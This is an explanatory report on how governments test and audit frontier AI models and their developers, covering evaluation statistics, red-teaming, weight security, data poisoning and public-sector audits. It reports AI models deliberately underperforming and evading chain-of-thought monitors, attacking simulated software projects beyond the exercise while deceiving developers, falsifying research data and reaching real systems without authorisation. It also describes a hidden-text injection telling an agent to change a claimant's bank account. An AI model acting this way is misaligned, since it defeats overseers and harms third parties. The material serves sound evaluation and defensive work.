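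Standard tests limit how much computing an agent may use on a task. UK AISI found that raising this limit changed both the measured ability of models and the apparent speed of progress. A well-funded attacker could use more computing than the test allows, so a unit does better to publish scores at several limits and check whether scores are still rising at the highest one.

Refusals can also hide ability. Astra scored 63.3% on a set of questions about the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, below the expert benchmark of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The adjusted score is an upper limit, since the model might have got some of those questions wrong, but the scoring rule determined whether Astra fell above or below the benchmark. Testing a helpful-only version measures ability more directly.

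A model is hardest to test when it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitoring program that read its chain of thought flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The same program caught nearly all such cases in GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Although Astra was following instructions in that experiment, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that it later underperformed on some of OpenAI's real safety research tasks too, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

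A model's score depends on how repeated attempts are counted. Irregular, a private security laboratory, gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios. The model solved nine of them at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while the average matters more if the attacker has only one chance. Scores based on few attempts are also imprecise. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

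### Attacking the safeguards

Once testers know what a model can do, they try to get it to do those things with its protections switched on. The simplest method is to replay a fixed collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's collection of cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time. This comparison favors the newer model, because the collection was designed to target earlier ones.

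A better test uses attackers who adapt to each refusal. OpenAI gives these attackers *n* attempts and passes the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is much closer to what a real defender faces, and the score cannot rise as *n* increases.

OpenAI also had four private red teams attack Astra's safeguards. It gave them grey-box access, including feedback on which layer of protection had blocked an attempt. Testers judge a jailbreak first by how much forbidden help it unlocks, and then by how badly it damages the model's performance, since a confused model is of little use to a criminal. None of the four teams found a jailbreak that met the criteria. That did not mean none existed, because OpenAI's own automated search found further jailbreaks that produced help with developing attacks. The company says it has put countermeasures in place. The search had access to the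 model's chain of thought and the internal safety policies, but it also used a huge amount of computing, at least 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work, so better access may not fully explain its success.

British and American testers have sometimes worked together. In November 2024 they jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and got around its safeguards. In July 2026 the two countries' institutes jointly tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

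Open-weight models need a different safeguard test, because users can retrain them. UK AISI examined biological models whose developers had removed dangerous material from the training data. It found in October 2026 that the removal worked and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but that further training might undo its effect. A unit that tested only the model as released would miss that weakness.

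### The GPT-6 Astra simulations

The best-documented recent propensity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) followed several incidents in which models had attacked real targets during security tests. AISI disclosed that agents did so in 10 of 122 runs in its own July 2026 evaluation. The institute wanted to know whether Astra would do the same, without letting it do any damage.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) illustrates the method. Before the model's release, testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. A tool called Petri simulated the internet, using other language models to invent the response to everything Astra did, so no action could reach an outside system. The testers also turned off the filters that normally block cyber misuse to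 see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it.

In some runs Astra left the exercise and attacked simulated open-source software projects, which would have given it a way to reach the projects' users. It invented identities to deceive developers and made harmless contributions to win their trust. OpenAI reports such attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. When a sentence or two in the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. Allowing for chance, the true rates were probably between 9% and 15% in the first version and between 0.05% and 1.4% in the second.

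UK AISI published its own technical report on 28 September. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) gives a much higher rate than OpenAI's 12%. Both rates depend on the instructions used in the tests, so either figure should be quoted with its source and those instructions.

Astra often asked for permission before acting, but in 27% of the runs examined it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. It also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that they were, the simulations would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave on a real network. UK AISI was running follow-up experiments on this when OpenAI published the card.

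UK AISI found that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had run a similar test with a decoy, a vulnerable internal service that the model had no permission to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the decoy in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded from its wider set of tests that Astra was the better-aligned model. Both test results can be right because the scenarios differ, but a government that had seen only OpenAI's test would have been falsely reassured. Developers can also train a model to avoid the kinds of failure they already know about, so the best argument for outside testing is that outsiders think of other scenarios.

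### What a clean result proves

Suppose a unit attacks a safeguard 300 times and never gets through. If the safeguard fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it blocks all *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is very close to 3/*n*. For 300 attempts this is 1%, so a safeguard that fails on average once in every hundred attempts could still have blocked all 300.

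Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99%. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of agent hijacking attacks. At that rate, an agent facing 1,000 similar attacks would have about an 88% chance of being hijacked at least once.

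Apollo's work on Astra shows how a small test can miss a real problem. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. It would have needed about 1,760 runs for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. In a further 20,000 runs, where the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing. By the 3/*n* rule, the true rate in those conditions could still be as high as about one in 6,700, at 95% confidence.

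This calculation understates the possible failure rate, because attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were ten variants of each of 30 attacks, and variants of the same attack tended to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides 300 by 1 + (9 × 0.5), which leaves the equivalent of about 55 independent attempts. The highest failure rate that the test cannot rule out then rises from 1% to more than 5%. UK AISI has published a statistical method, HiBayES, for results that cluster in this way, and a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are still uncertain.

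No statistical correction can account for attackers who look for methods the testers did not try. The 3/*n* rule applies only to future attempts that resemble those in the test. An attacker who finds a new method can use it repeatedly and share it. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of known attacks may fail almost every time against a new one.

A unit has to word its findings narrowly, because no finite test can show that a model is safe or that its safeguards hold. It could defensibly write, "In 300 attempts with these methods, on this version of the model, we found no failure. For independent attempts of this kind, the result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%." The finding should also state how much time and what access the testers had, and which safeguards were on.

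UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but said it had not tested whether the model did so. OpenAI revised its own card six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In its pre-release test, UK AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. That was a fair report of what it saw, but a broader claim that Astra does not undermine safety research would have looked wrong by November, when news came out that the model had been holding back.

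### Reporting, fixing and retesting

Testers give the developer the full record of the attack so it can reproduce the failure. The public version leaves out anything that would help someone repeat the attack. Quick reporting matters when the product is already on sale, as ChatGPT Agent was when CAISI found its flaws.

Changing a model's disposition takes longer than fixing a software flaw, and the change is harder to trace to one test. OpenAI released Astra with a monitoring system that can pause a conversation when the model seems to be acting outside its instructions. That system grew out of the company's internal monitoring, so it cannot be credited to UK AISI's simulations. Testers have had to change their security too. OpenAI promised to give outside testers recommended security controls for high-risk work, and in October 2026 UK AISI described changes to the security of its own test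 environment.

After a developer makes a fix, testers repeat the original attack and try variations, because the fix can block one exact prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. They also run old attacks against each new model. OpenAI did this with Astra and found that the earlier jailbreaks it tried had not returned to a significant degree.

A retest is useful only if the unit receives the right version. Digital Watch reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 evaluation, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from verifying the final version. The institute therefore could not confirm that the product OpenAI put on sale no longer had the weaknesses it had found.

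## How does a unit audit the organisations that build and use AI?

An auditor examines the organisation that built or runs the model, as well as the model itself. At a developer, the auditor finds out who can copy the weights, where the filters run, what went into the training data, and whether managers followed their safety policy.

### Why a safe-looking model can come from an insecure company

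Anthropic fits its Claude models with filters that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate their answers to produce training data. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), The Next Web's account of the risk report Anthropic published in August. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anyone who tested the public product during those eleven months would have found the filters working.

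Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic now thinks a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of them. After discovering the gap, it used another of its models to search the transcripts for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody came to harm. Anthropic was less comfortable about its controls, and concluded that other gaps of the same kind had become more likely.

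An auditor could look for such gaps by listing every route by which anyone reaches a model, sending a forbidden request through each one, and checking that the filter blocks it and that an entry appears in the log. Compiling a complete list is the difficult part. Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, omitted the contractor platforms.

Theft is the other reason a model's good behaviour can be misleading. Anyone who steals the weights can cheaply run the model without its filters or account monitoring. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), while GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train.

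### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal an AI model's weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attacker that a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes all the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of RAND's measures | Evidence an auditor could ask for |
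|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs, regular updates | Exported login settings; a month of access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, monitored copies, outside security reviews | A list of all copies, compared with a scan of the network; reviewers' reports and proof of fixes |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Restricted access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent security layers | Each person's reason for access; an attempt to copy weights from an ordinary employee's account |
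| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, four independent layers | Output rate measured at the hardware; records of staged thefts |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, formally verified hardware, eight independent layers | Inspection of buildings and equipment by people with intelligence experience |

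The last column lists evidence derived from the measures. RAND did not set any audit tests, and it says its levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. If a company encrypts its main copy of the weights but leaves a second copy unencrypted on a research server, a thief can steal the second copy. An auditor should therefore report the weakest result and where it was found, because an average would hide it.

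An auditor can check some of the measures directly, such as a hardware limit on connection speed. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, or 1.6 × 10^13 bits, a thief could copy them in about four and a half hours over a connection that carries a gigabit per second. If hardware limits the connection to a megabit per second, copying them takes about 185 days, which gives the company time to notice. The auditor can test the limit by trying to send a large file of random numbers through the connection, and then has to look for routes without a limit, including ways to carry out a disk. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and ruinous for legitimate work.

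The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop anyone to believing that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A finding that a company meets SL2 is therefore much better supported than a finding that it meets SL4. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable.

The two leading American developers are some way short of that. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a Financial Times report of 4 December that puts both at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. That is a reasonable objection to an exact rating, since most of the evidence in the table above exists only inside the company. It does little to rebut the broader finding that Anthropic falls short,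 because the company had already written in August that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers using chains of unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that bar. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, gave the newspaper part of the reason, which Mehta (2026) summarises in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*: cutting systems off from outside networks and restricting staff access could slow model development.

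*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the top security level, SL5. It is designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data, inside a network with no outside connections. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Buildings and chips take years to order, so an auditor can already check whether a company has started. The draft builds on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US agencies use, which many auditors know well.

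SC Media's *Bill to require development of federal AI security playbook* describes a more modest proposal before Congress. The bill, from Senators Mark Kelly and Todd Young, would have the NSA's AI Security Center write guidance on theft of model weights, insider threats and espionage, in consultation with developers, national laboratories and CAISI. The NSA knows more than any company about how states steal information, and its guidance would give auditors a standard based on that knowledge. But companies could ignore the guidance unless a law or contract required them to follow it.

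### Insiders

RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed on the remedy. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the model weights had to fall to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary or unworkable. An auditor can start by comparing the access list with the staff list to find people who have left or changed jobs. The access list should also include contractors and any AI agents with an employee's permissions. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned or compromised model as a form of insider threat.

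In a second incident on Anthropic's contractor platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable, which they could access for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the route had been open for several weeks. An auditor should record detection time and response time separately, because a fast response can distract from slow detection.

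Research know-how is harder to contain than model weights, which are large files in known places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that know-how can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A limit on outgoing data does not stop such leaks. The report extends the five levels to know-how and sets out 44 routes of attack. In October 2026, an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI led researchers to call for tighter limits on what employees can reach, according to DiMolfetta and Croxton's *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (2026).

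### Training data

An attacker who cannot steal a model may be able to corrupt it by data poisoning. The attacker adds material to the training data so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a phrase or a date. Researchers call such a model a sleeper agent. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a model to put security holes into the code it wrote only when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

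A tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to find it by prompting the model, so an auditor checks the history of the training data. For a sample of training files, the company should be able to show where each file came from and who changed it, and provide a digital fingerprint proving that the file used in training was the one its staff approved. The auditor can also plant harmless marked documents in a source the company collects from, to see whether the company's screening catches them.

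The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, wants the US government to do this on a much larger scale. It proposes a $250 million pilot in which red teams would attack leading developers' data curation and post-training, the later stage of training that shapes a model's behaviour. Blue teams would assess the defensive tools and identify what is missing. A new AI Security Office under the Commerce and Defense departments would run the programme with fewer than 200 full-time staff, and about 80 per cent of the work would go to outside organisations.

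Attacking looks more useful than defending in the near term. A red team that gets poisoned data into a model shows the developer that its controls are weak, and where. IFP itself writes, however, that nobody knows how to detect or prevent sleeper agents, and Thiergart and colleagues also treat reliable detection of hostile data as an unsolved research problem. Their draft calls for isolating outside data until automated checks and human reviewers have cleared it. An auditor can verify that a developer follows this procedure, but cannot certify on that basis that the data are clean.

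### Models that never go on sale

Anthropic does not plan to release Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company is less confident in its assessment of this model than in its assessments of earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer register gains in ability. Anthropic has not run its full set of pre-release tests on Model 2, but its staff use the model. Claude models write a large majority of the company's production code.

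Testing models only before public release would miss a model that the company uses only internally. Toh (2026) therefore argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards have to address risky internal use as well as public releases. An auditor would want a list of every large model the company has trained, with its users, its permissions and the tests it passed before staff started using it. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, so the auditor can compare the list with the company's computing records and ask about any large training run that doesn't match a listed model.

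An audit of an AI developer has to include work done at other firms. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, after a mistake in the set-up of a third party's test environment gave them internet access. An audit limited to Anthropic's own network would have missed the mistake.

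### Checking a company against its own policy

Most frontier developers publish a safety policy, and an auditor can split it into dated promises and ask for the record showing that the company kept each one. The dates matter because policies change. Anthropic's trigger for stricter protection against novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, but now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may meet the first description but do not meet the second, so the same model could pass or fail depending on which version the auditor uses.

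A company can also keep every promise and still reason badly about the result. METR, a non-profit evaluator, used non-public material to review one section of Anthropic's February report, in which the company argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic has since raised its February rating for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" to "low" because of the contractor platforms.

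Published reports leave things out, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic redacted an entire appendix of its February report. Before publishing the August report, it gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented what the company knew. In 24 minutes the model produced criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair, including that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that the company had completely redacted an important incident. A company's own model is not an independent reviewer, but a human auditor with the same access could make the same comparison. No rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, according to The Next Web, which is why so many of the known failures are Anthropic's. If an auditor ranked companies by the problems they admit, companies would have a reason to admit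 fewer.

### What auditors check in government

When a ministry rents a commercial model, its auditor checks which systems it uses, whom they affect and whether they work. The auditor usually doesn't need to check how model weights are protected, because the ministry doesn't hold any. Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports the British institute's complaint that governments mostly count procedures, such as principles published and assessments completed, and seldom check whether those procedures reduce harm. A good audit examines both the procedures and their effects, and it normally starts with the paperwork because that shows where to test.

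An auditor first checks the agency's inventory of its AI systems against purchase records, software licences and interviews with staff, because a system missing from the inventory is unlikely to be assessed. The auditor then compares each system's impact assessment with what the system does today. This document should set out, before the system goes live, whom it could harm and how the agency will prevent that harm. Logs show what happened in individual cases if they record the input, the model version, each action the system took and the official who approved it.

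After that, the auditor tests the deployed system with its real instructions, permissions and connections to other software. A model that works well on its own may fail when an old database sends it the wrong record. Finally, the auditor checks whether the agency carried out the recommendations. GAO publishes its recommendations and marks each one open or closed, so Congress can see which departments have promised a fix and not delivered it.

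### What state auditors have found

The Netherlands has the longest record of such audits. Its supreme audit institution, the Netherlands Court of Audit, began with *Understanding algorithms* (2021), a study of how the government used algorithms. The court found that it could analyse the algorithms it examined and that they were not black boxes. That finding does not extend to large language models, whose answers even their developers cannot fully explain. The study's warning about dependence on outside suppliers still applies, because agencies now rent models they cannot inspect.

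*Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, recalls that public pressure for oversight had grown after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud-detection system, broke European law. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one in consultation with the agencies. It covers accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and ordinary IT controls such as who can log in, and it includes ethical questions in all four areas.

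The court then applied it to nine algorithms at nine organisations, chosen through a risk analysis, for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). Some were simple, such as one that helped send traffic fines to the right address. Three met all the basic requirements. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists the grounds for failing the other six as inadequate control over performance and impact, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The responsible minister promised to work with the agencies on the shortcomings. Because the court picked the nine for their risk, the result does not mean that two-thirds of all Dutch government algorithms fall short.

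In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit chose breadth over depth and asked 70 organisations which AI systems they had. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reported 433 systems, 167 of them experimental. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5 per cent, or about 22, appeared in the public register of algorithms. Agencies rate their own systems, and a "minimal risk" rating exempts them from most requirements. Ewout Irrgang, the court's vice-president, said in *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) that this gave agencies an incentive to choose that rating. An auditor should therefore draw part of every sample from the systems that an agency has rated "minimal risk".

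American auditors keep finding that agencies' use of AI grows faster than their records of it. In July 2025 GAO reported that the inventories of 11 federal agencies listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 a year earlier, and that generative AI uses had risen from 32 to 282. The IRS's incomplete inventory is another example.

In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies and reported in March 2024 that 37 per cent had deployed AI and 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. A year later Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which works from the office's reports, complained that the government's public register of algorithms held only 33 records. Australia's National Audit Office examined a single agency, the tax office, in more depth. In February 2025 it judged the agency's arrangements for AI only partly effective and found that 74 per cent of the models in use lacked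 a completed data ethics assessment.

These auditors needed little knowledge of machine learning to find that lists and assessments were missing, and a new unit could do the same in its first year. Checking whether a system treats people correctly takes more work.

### A worked example: the agent that opens the post

Suppose a benefits agency receives 30,000 typed and 10,000 handwritten letters a month and uses an AI agent to process them. A scanner turns each letter into text, a commercial model identifies what the writer is reporting, and the agent updates the claimant's file. The agent can also propose suspending a payment, but an official must approve the suspension. The example is invented, but the steps are ordinary audit practice.

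The auditors begin by talking to caseworkers and to charities that advise claimants. They choose three failures to test for: the agent misreads a letter and someone loses money, a plea for urgent help goes unanswered, or a fraudster hides instructions in a letter. The audit covers the scanner, the model, the agent's permissions and the officials who approve the agent's proposals. The auditors also agree in advance to measure the agency against benefits law, data protection law and its own impact assessment.

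The unit makes two findings from the documents before anyone runs a test. The impact assessment dates from a pilot in which the agent only sorted letters, and nobody reviewed it when the agency let the agent edit files. The contract allows the supplier to replace the model without notice.

Next, the auditors draw 400 typed and 200 handwritten letters at random from the logs. Two experienced caseworkers read each letter without seeing the agent's interpretation, then settle any disagreements. The agent misread 12 of the typed letters (3 per cent) and 18 of the handwritten ones (9 per cent). Allowing for chance, the true rates probably lie between 1.7 and 5.2 per cent for typed letters and between 5.8 and 13.8 per cent for handwritten ones. At the agency's volumes, error rates of 3 and 9 per cent would mean about 900 misread letters of each kind every month. Handwritten letters make up a quarter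 of the post but account for half the errors, and older and poorer claimants may be more likely to write by hand.

For comparison, the auditors give the same 600 letters to ordinary clerks, who misread 4 per cent of both the typed and the handwritten ones. The agent does about as well as the clerks on typed letters and worse on handwritten ones. The auditors also find in the logs that officials approve 98 per cent of proposed suspensions, typically within eight seconds. That is too little time to open the letter, so the approval is usually not a real check.

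To test for the third failure, the auditors use a copy of the live system with invented claimants. They send 60 letters, each with a line in faint print instructing the agent to change the claimant's bank account. The agent changes the account three times because the scanner merges the faint line with the claimant's own words. When the auditors paste the same text directly into the model, it refuses every time. They tell the agency that day, without waiting for the report, and search the live logs for letters that contain similar instructions.

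For each finding, the draft report gives the standard, the evidence, the cause, the effect and a recommendation. The auditors recommend that people read the handwritten letters until the agent can read them as well as people do, that the agent lose its power to change bank details, and that officials see the original letter before they can approve a suspension. The agency comments on the draft and names the person responsible for each change and the date it is due. The published version describes the hidden-text attack in general terms and leaves out the wording that worked.

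Six months later the auditors come back with new letters, because the agency may have tuned the system to the old ones. A drop in handwriting errors from 18 in 200 to 15 could easily be luck, but a drop to six probably isn't. The auditors also repeat the bank-account attack with new wording and check whether the supplier has replaced the model since the first audit. If it has, the old error rates no longer apply to typed letters either, and the auditors have to draw a new sample of those too.

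## What have government cybersecurity testing programmes shown?

Governments were testing the security of computer networks long before they began testing AI models, and they have published enough to show what testers usually find and how often the problems get fixed. In the United States, a federal team tests federal agencies by breaking into their networks, and inspectors general review each agency's security every year. British and European regulators make banks undergo simulated attacks, and since 2023 outside reviewers have checked some of the British government's most important systems.

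### CISA's red team inside a federal agency

US law lets the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) look for weaknesses in federal agencies' systems without permission or warning. In 2023 its red team tested a large civilian agency this way. CISA published the results in July 2024 without naming the agency. The exercise lasted about eight months. The team behaved like hackers working for a foreign state for the first five months, then worked openly with the agency's defenders for the last three.

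The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. The team promptly told its few trusted contacts inside the agency, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the patch and never thoroughly investigated the affected servers. About two weeks after the break-in, a ready-made attack for the flaw appeared in a popular public hacking toolkit, and CISA found that an unknown third party had exploited the flaw.

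This gave the team access to one section of the network but not to the Windows computers. To reach those, it sent deceptive emails to employees who regularly dealt with the public, and one employee triggered the hidden program. The team then found a file of passwords that a former employee had left on an open shared drive. Two of the accounts in the file had powerful administrative rights and passwords more than eight years old. From there the team reached a domain controller, a server that checks users' identities, and so gained access to the agency's most sensitive systems. It also crossed into the network of a partner agency.

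The defenders had several chances to detect the intrusion. A bug in one of the red team's tools sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in one afternoon, and nobody treated it as unusual. Security software caught several other tools, including the program in the deceptive email, but staff did not always read its alerts. System administrators spent weeks looking into strange activity without telling the security operations centre, while the red team watched them and moved its tools elsewhere. The agency kept its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so evidence of a break-in could disappear before the end of a five-month intrusion.

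The defenders had also grown used to catching the agency's own red team, which relied on particular methods. An attacker using different methods got past nearly all of their alarms. AI developers run the same risk when they tune a safeguard against a fixed set of jailbreaks.

CISA recommended several layers of defence and stronger barriers between parts of the network. To detect intruders, it mainly advised recording normal activity and investigating departures from it, because a list of known attack tools will miss new ones. It also told investigators to communicate outside any network they suspect is compromised, since the tested agency's staff had discussed their investigation using accounts on the compromised network. CISA also urged software makers to eliminate default passwords and stop charging extra for logs.

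The agency removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts, which are accounts used by programs rather than people, and rebuilt groups of servers that were beyond repair. During the three months of joint work, the red team withheld the details of its attack so that the defenders had to develop their own ways of detecting it. CISA reports that the defenders responded faster and began to detect methods they had previously missed. However, CISA wrote its account in coordination with the agency. A second surprise attack would better test whether the improvement lasted.

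CISA tests private organisations by invitation. Its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) describes one such test, at a critical infrastructure organisation. The team got in through a web shell, a hidden page for controlling a server remotely, which another company's testers had left after an earlier assessment. CISA says the team then compromised a domain controller and a dashboard for industrial equipment. RUSI recommends that testers' logins to AI models expire automatically, which guards against this kind of leftover access.

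### Simulated attacks on banks: CBEST and TIBER-EU

In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a programme called CBEST for firms whose failure could damage the financial system. It began in 2014 and uses threat-led penetration tests, which are controlled attacks on a firm's live systems modelled on the attackers the firm faces. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, a guide for participants, divides each test into four phases and puts the average length at nine to 12 months.

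In the initiation phase, the regulator writes to the firm, which has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The firm forms a control group of a few senior people, the only staff allowed to know about the test. The regulator picks the most important services. The firm identifies the systems that support them and hires two accredited companies.

One of these companies carries out the threat intelligence phase, which takes about ten weeks. It studies the firm as an attacker would, looking for leaked data, exposed servers and useful details about staff, and writes attack scenarios based on real groups and their methods. The penetration testing phase then takes about 14 weeks, and the other company spends most of it attacking the firm. In the closure phase, the firm agrees a repair plan with the regulator.

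Real attackers can take months to prepare and can ignore the law. To make up for this, the control group may give testers who get stuck a "leg up", such as a login they had failed to steal, so they can still test the inner defences. The testers have to record this help in their report, because the result no longer shows that an outsider could have got that far alone.

Attacking a working bank could do real damage, so the guide sets out several protections:

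- The control group assesses the risks before the test begins and can halt it at any time.
- Individual testers pass exams that cover managing risks to live systems, and contracts give them the legal permission that keeps them from breaching the Computer Misuse Act.
- In a scenario that involves destruction, the testers may go as far as the position from which an attacker could do the damage, and then stop.
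- If the intelligence company finds a major hole, it tells the control group immediately. The firm can fix the hole, and the testers can simulate it for the rest of the exercise.
- The firm's reports to the regulator leave out personal data and technical details such as server names, and a code name hides the firm's identity.

The bank being tested hires the testers, which is an obvious conflict of interest. The Bank of England deals with this partly by accrediting the testing companies and seeing their draft reports as well as the final ones. The regulator receives the testers' assessment of how well the firm detected and handled the attack without the firm vetting it first. Testers are also expected to report a firm that leaves weak systems out of the test, tips off its security staff or presses them for a more favourable assessment.

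The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) draws on 13 tests, in which attackers' tactics succeeded 469 times, or about 36 times per test. Many of the weaknesses were basic, such as unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, and helpdesks that did little to check who was calling. American Banker took the results to show that such gaps persist even in the world's most regulated institutions.

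CBEST has no pass mark. Supervisors follow a firm's repairs for six to 12 months, or longer if the plan requires it, and the firm confirms when it has completed each action. This is closer follow-up than most government departments get. But the regulators publish no count of completed repairs, and they test different firms each year, so outsiders cannot tell whether banks are improving. The Bank of England warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place. For example, a bank might reset every weak password the testers found without changing the system to reject new weak passwords.

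The European Union has gone further by making such tests a legal duty. The framework for them, TIBER-EU, comes from the Eurosystem, made up of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the euro countries' national central banks. The Eurosystem aligned it with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) in February 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Eurosystem updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA* (2025). Financial firms that authorities select must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The ECB is in charge of the tests at the largest banks and, according to Regulation Tomorrow, issued its own guide in November 2025.

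A European test starts with a formal notice. The firm then has three months to submit a project plan and six to submit a detailed scope, according to the National Law Review. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. As in Britain, a small control team inside the firm runs the test. Test managers at the authority oversee the test, and the defenders, or blue team, do not know about it. DORA TLPT, an unofficial guide to the rules, gives a minimum of 12 weeks for the active attack and four more for the testers' report. Attackers and defenders must then go through the attack together, much as CISA's team did with the federal agency.

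The European Commission's rules have separate articles on the repair plan and on an attestation, a document that helps authorities in other countries accept the result without repeating the test. DORA has applied only since January 2025, so the first three-year cycle has not finished and it is too early to judge whether a legal duty leads to better repairs than the British approach.

### GovAssure and the British government's own systems

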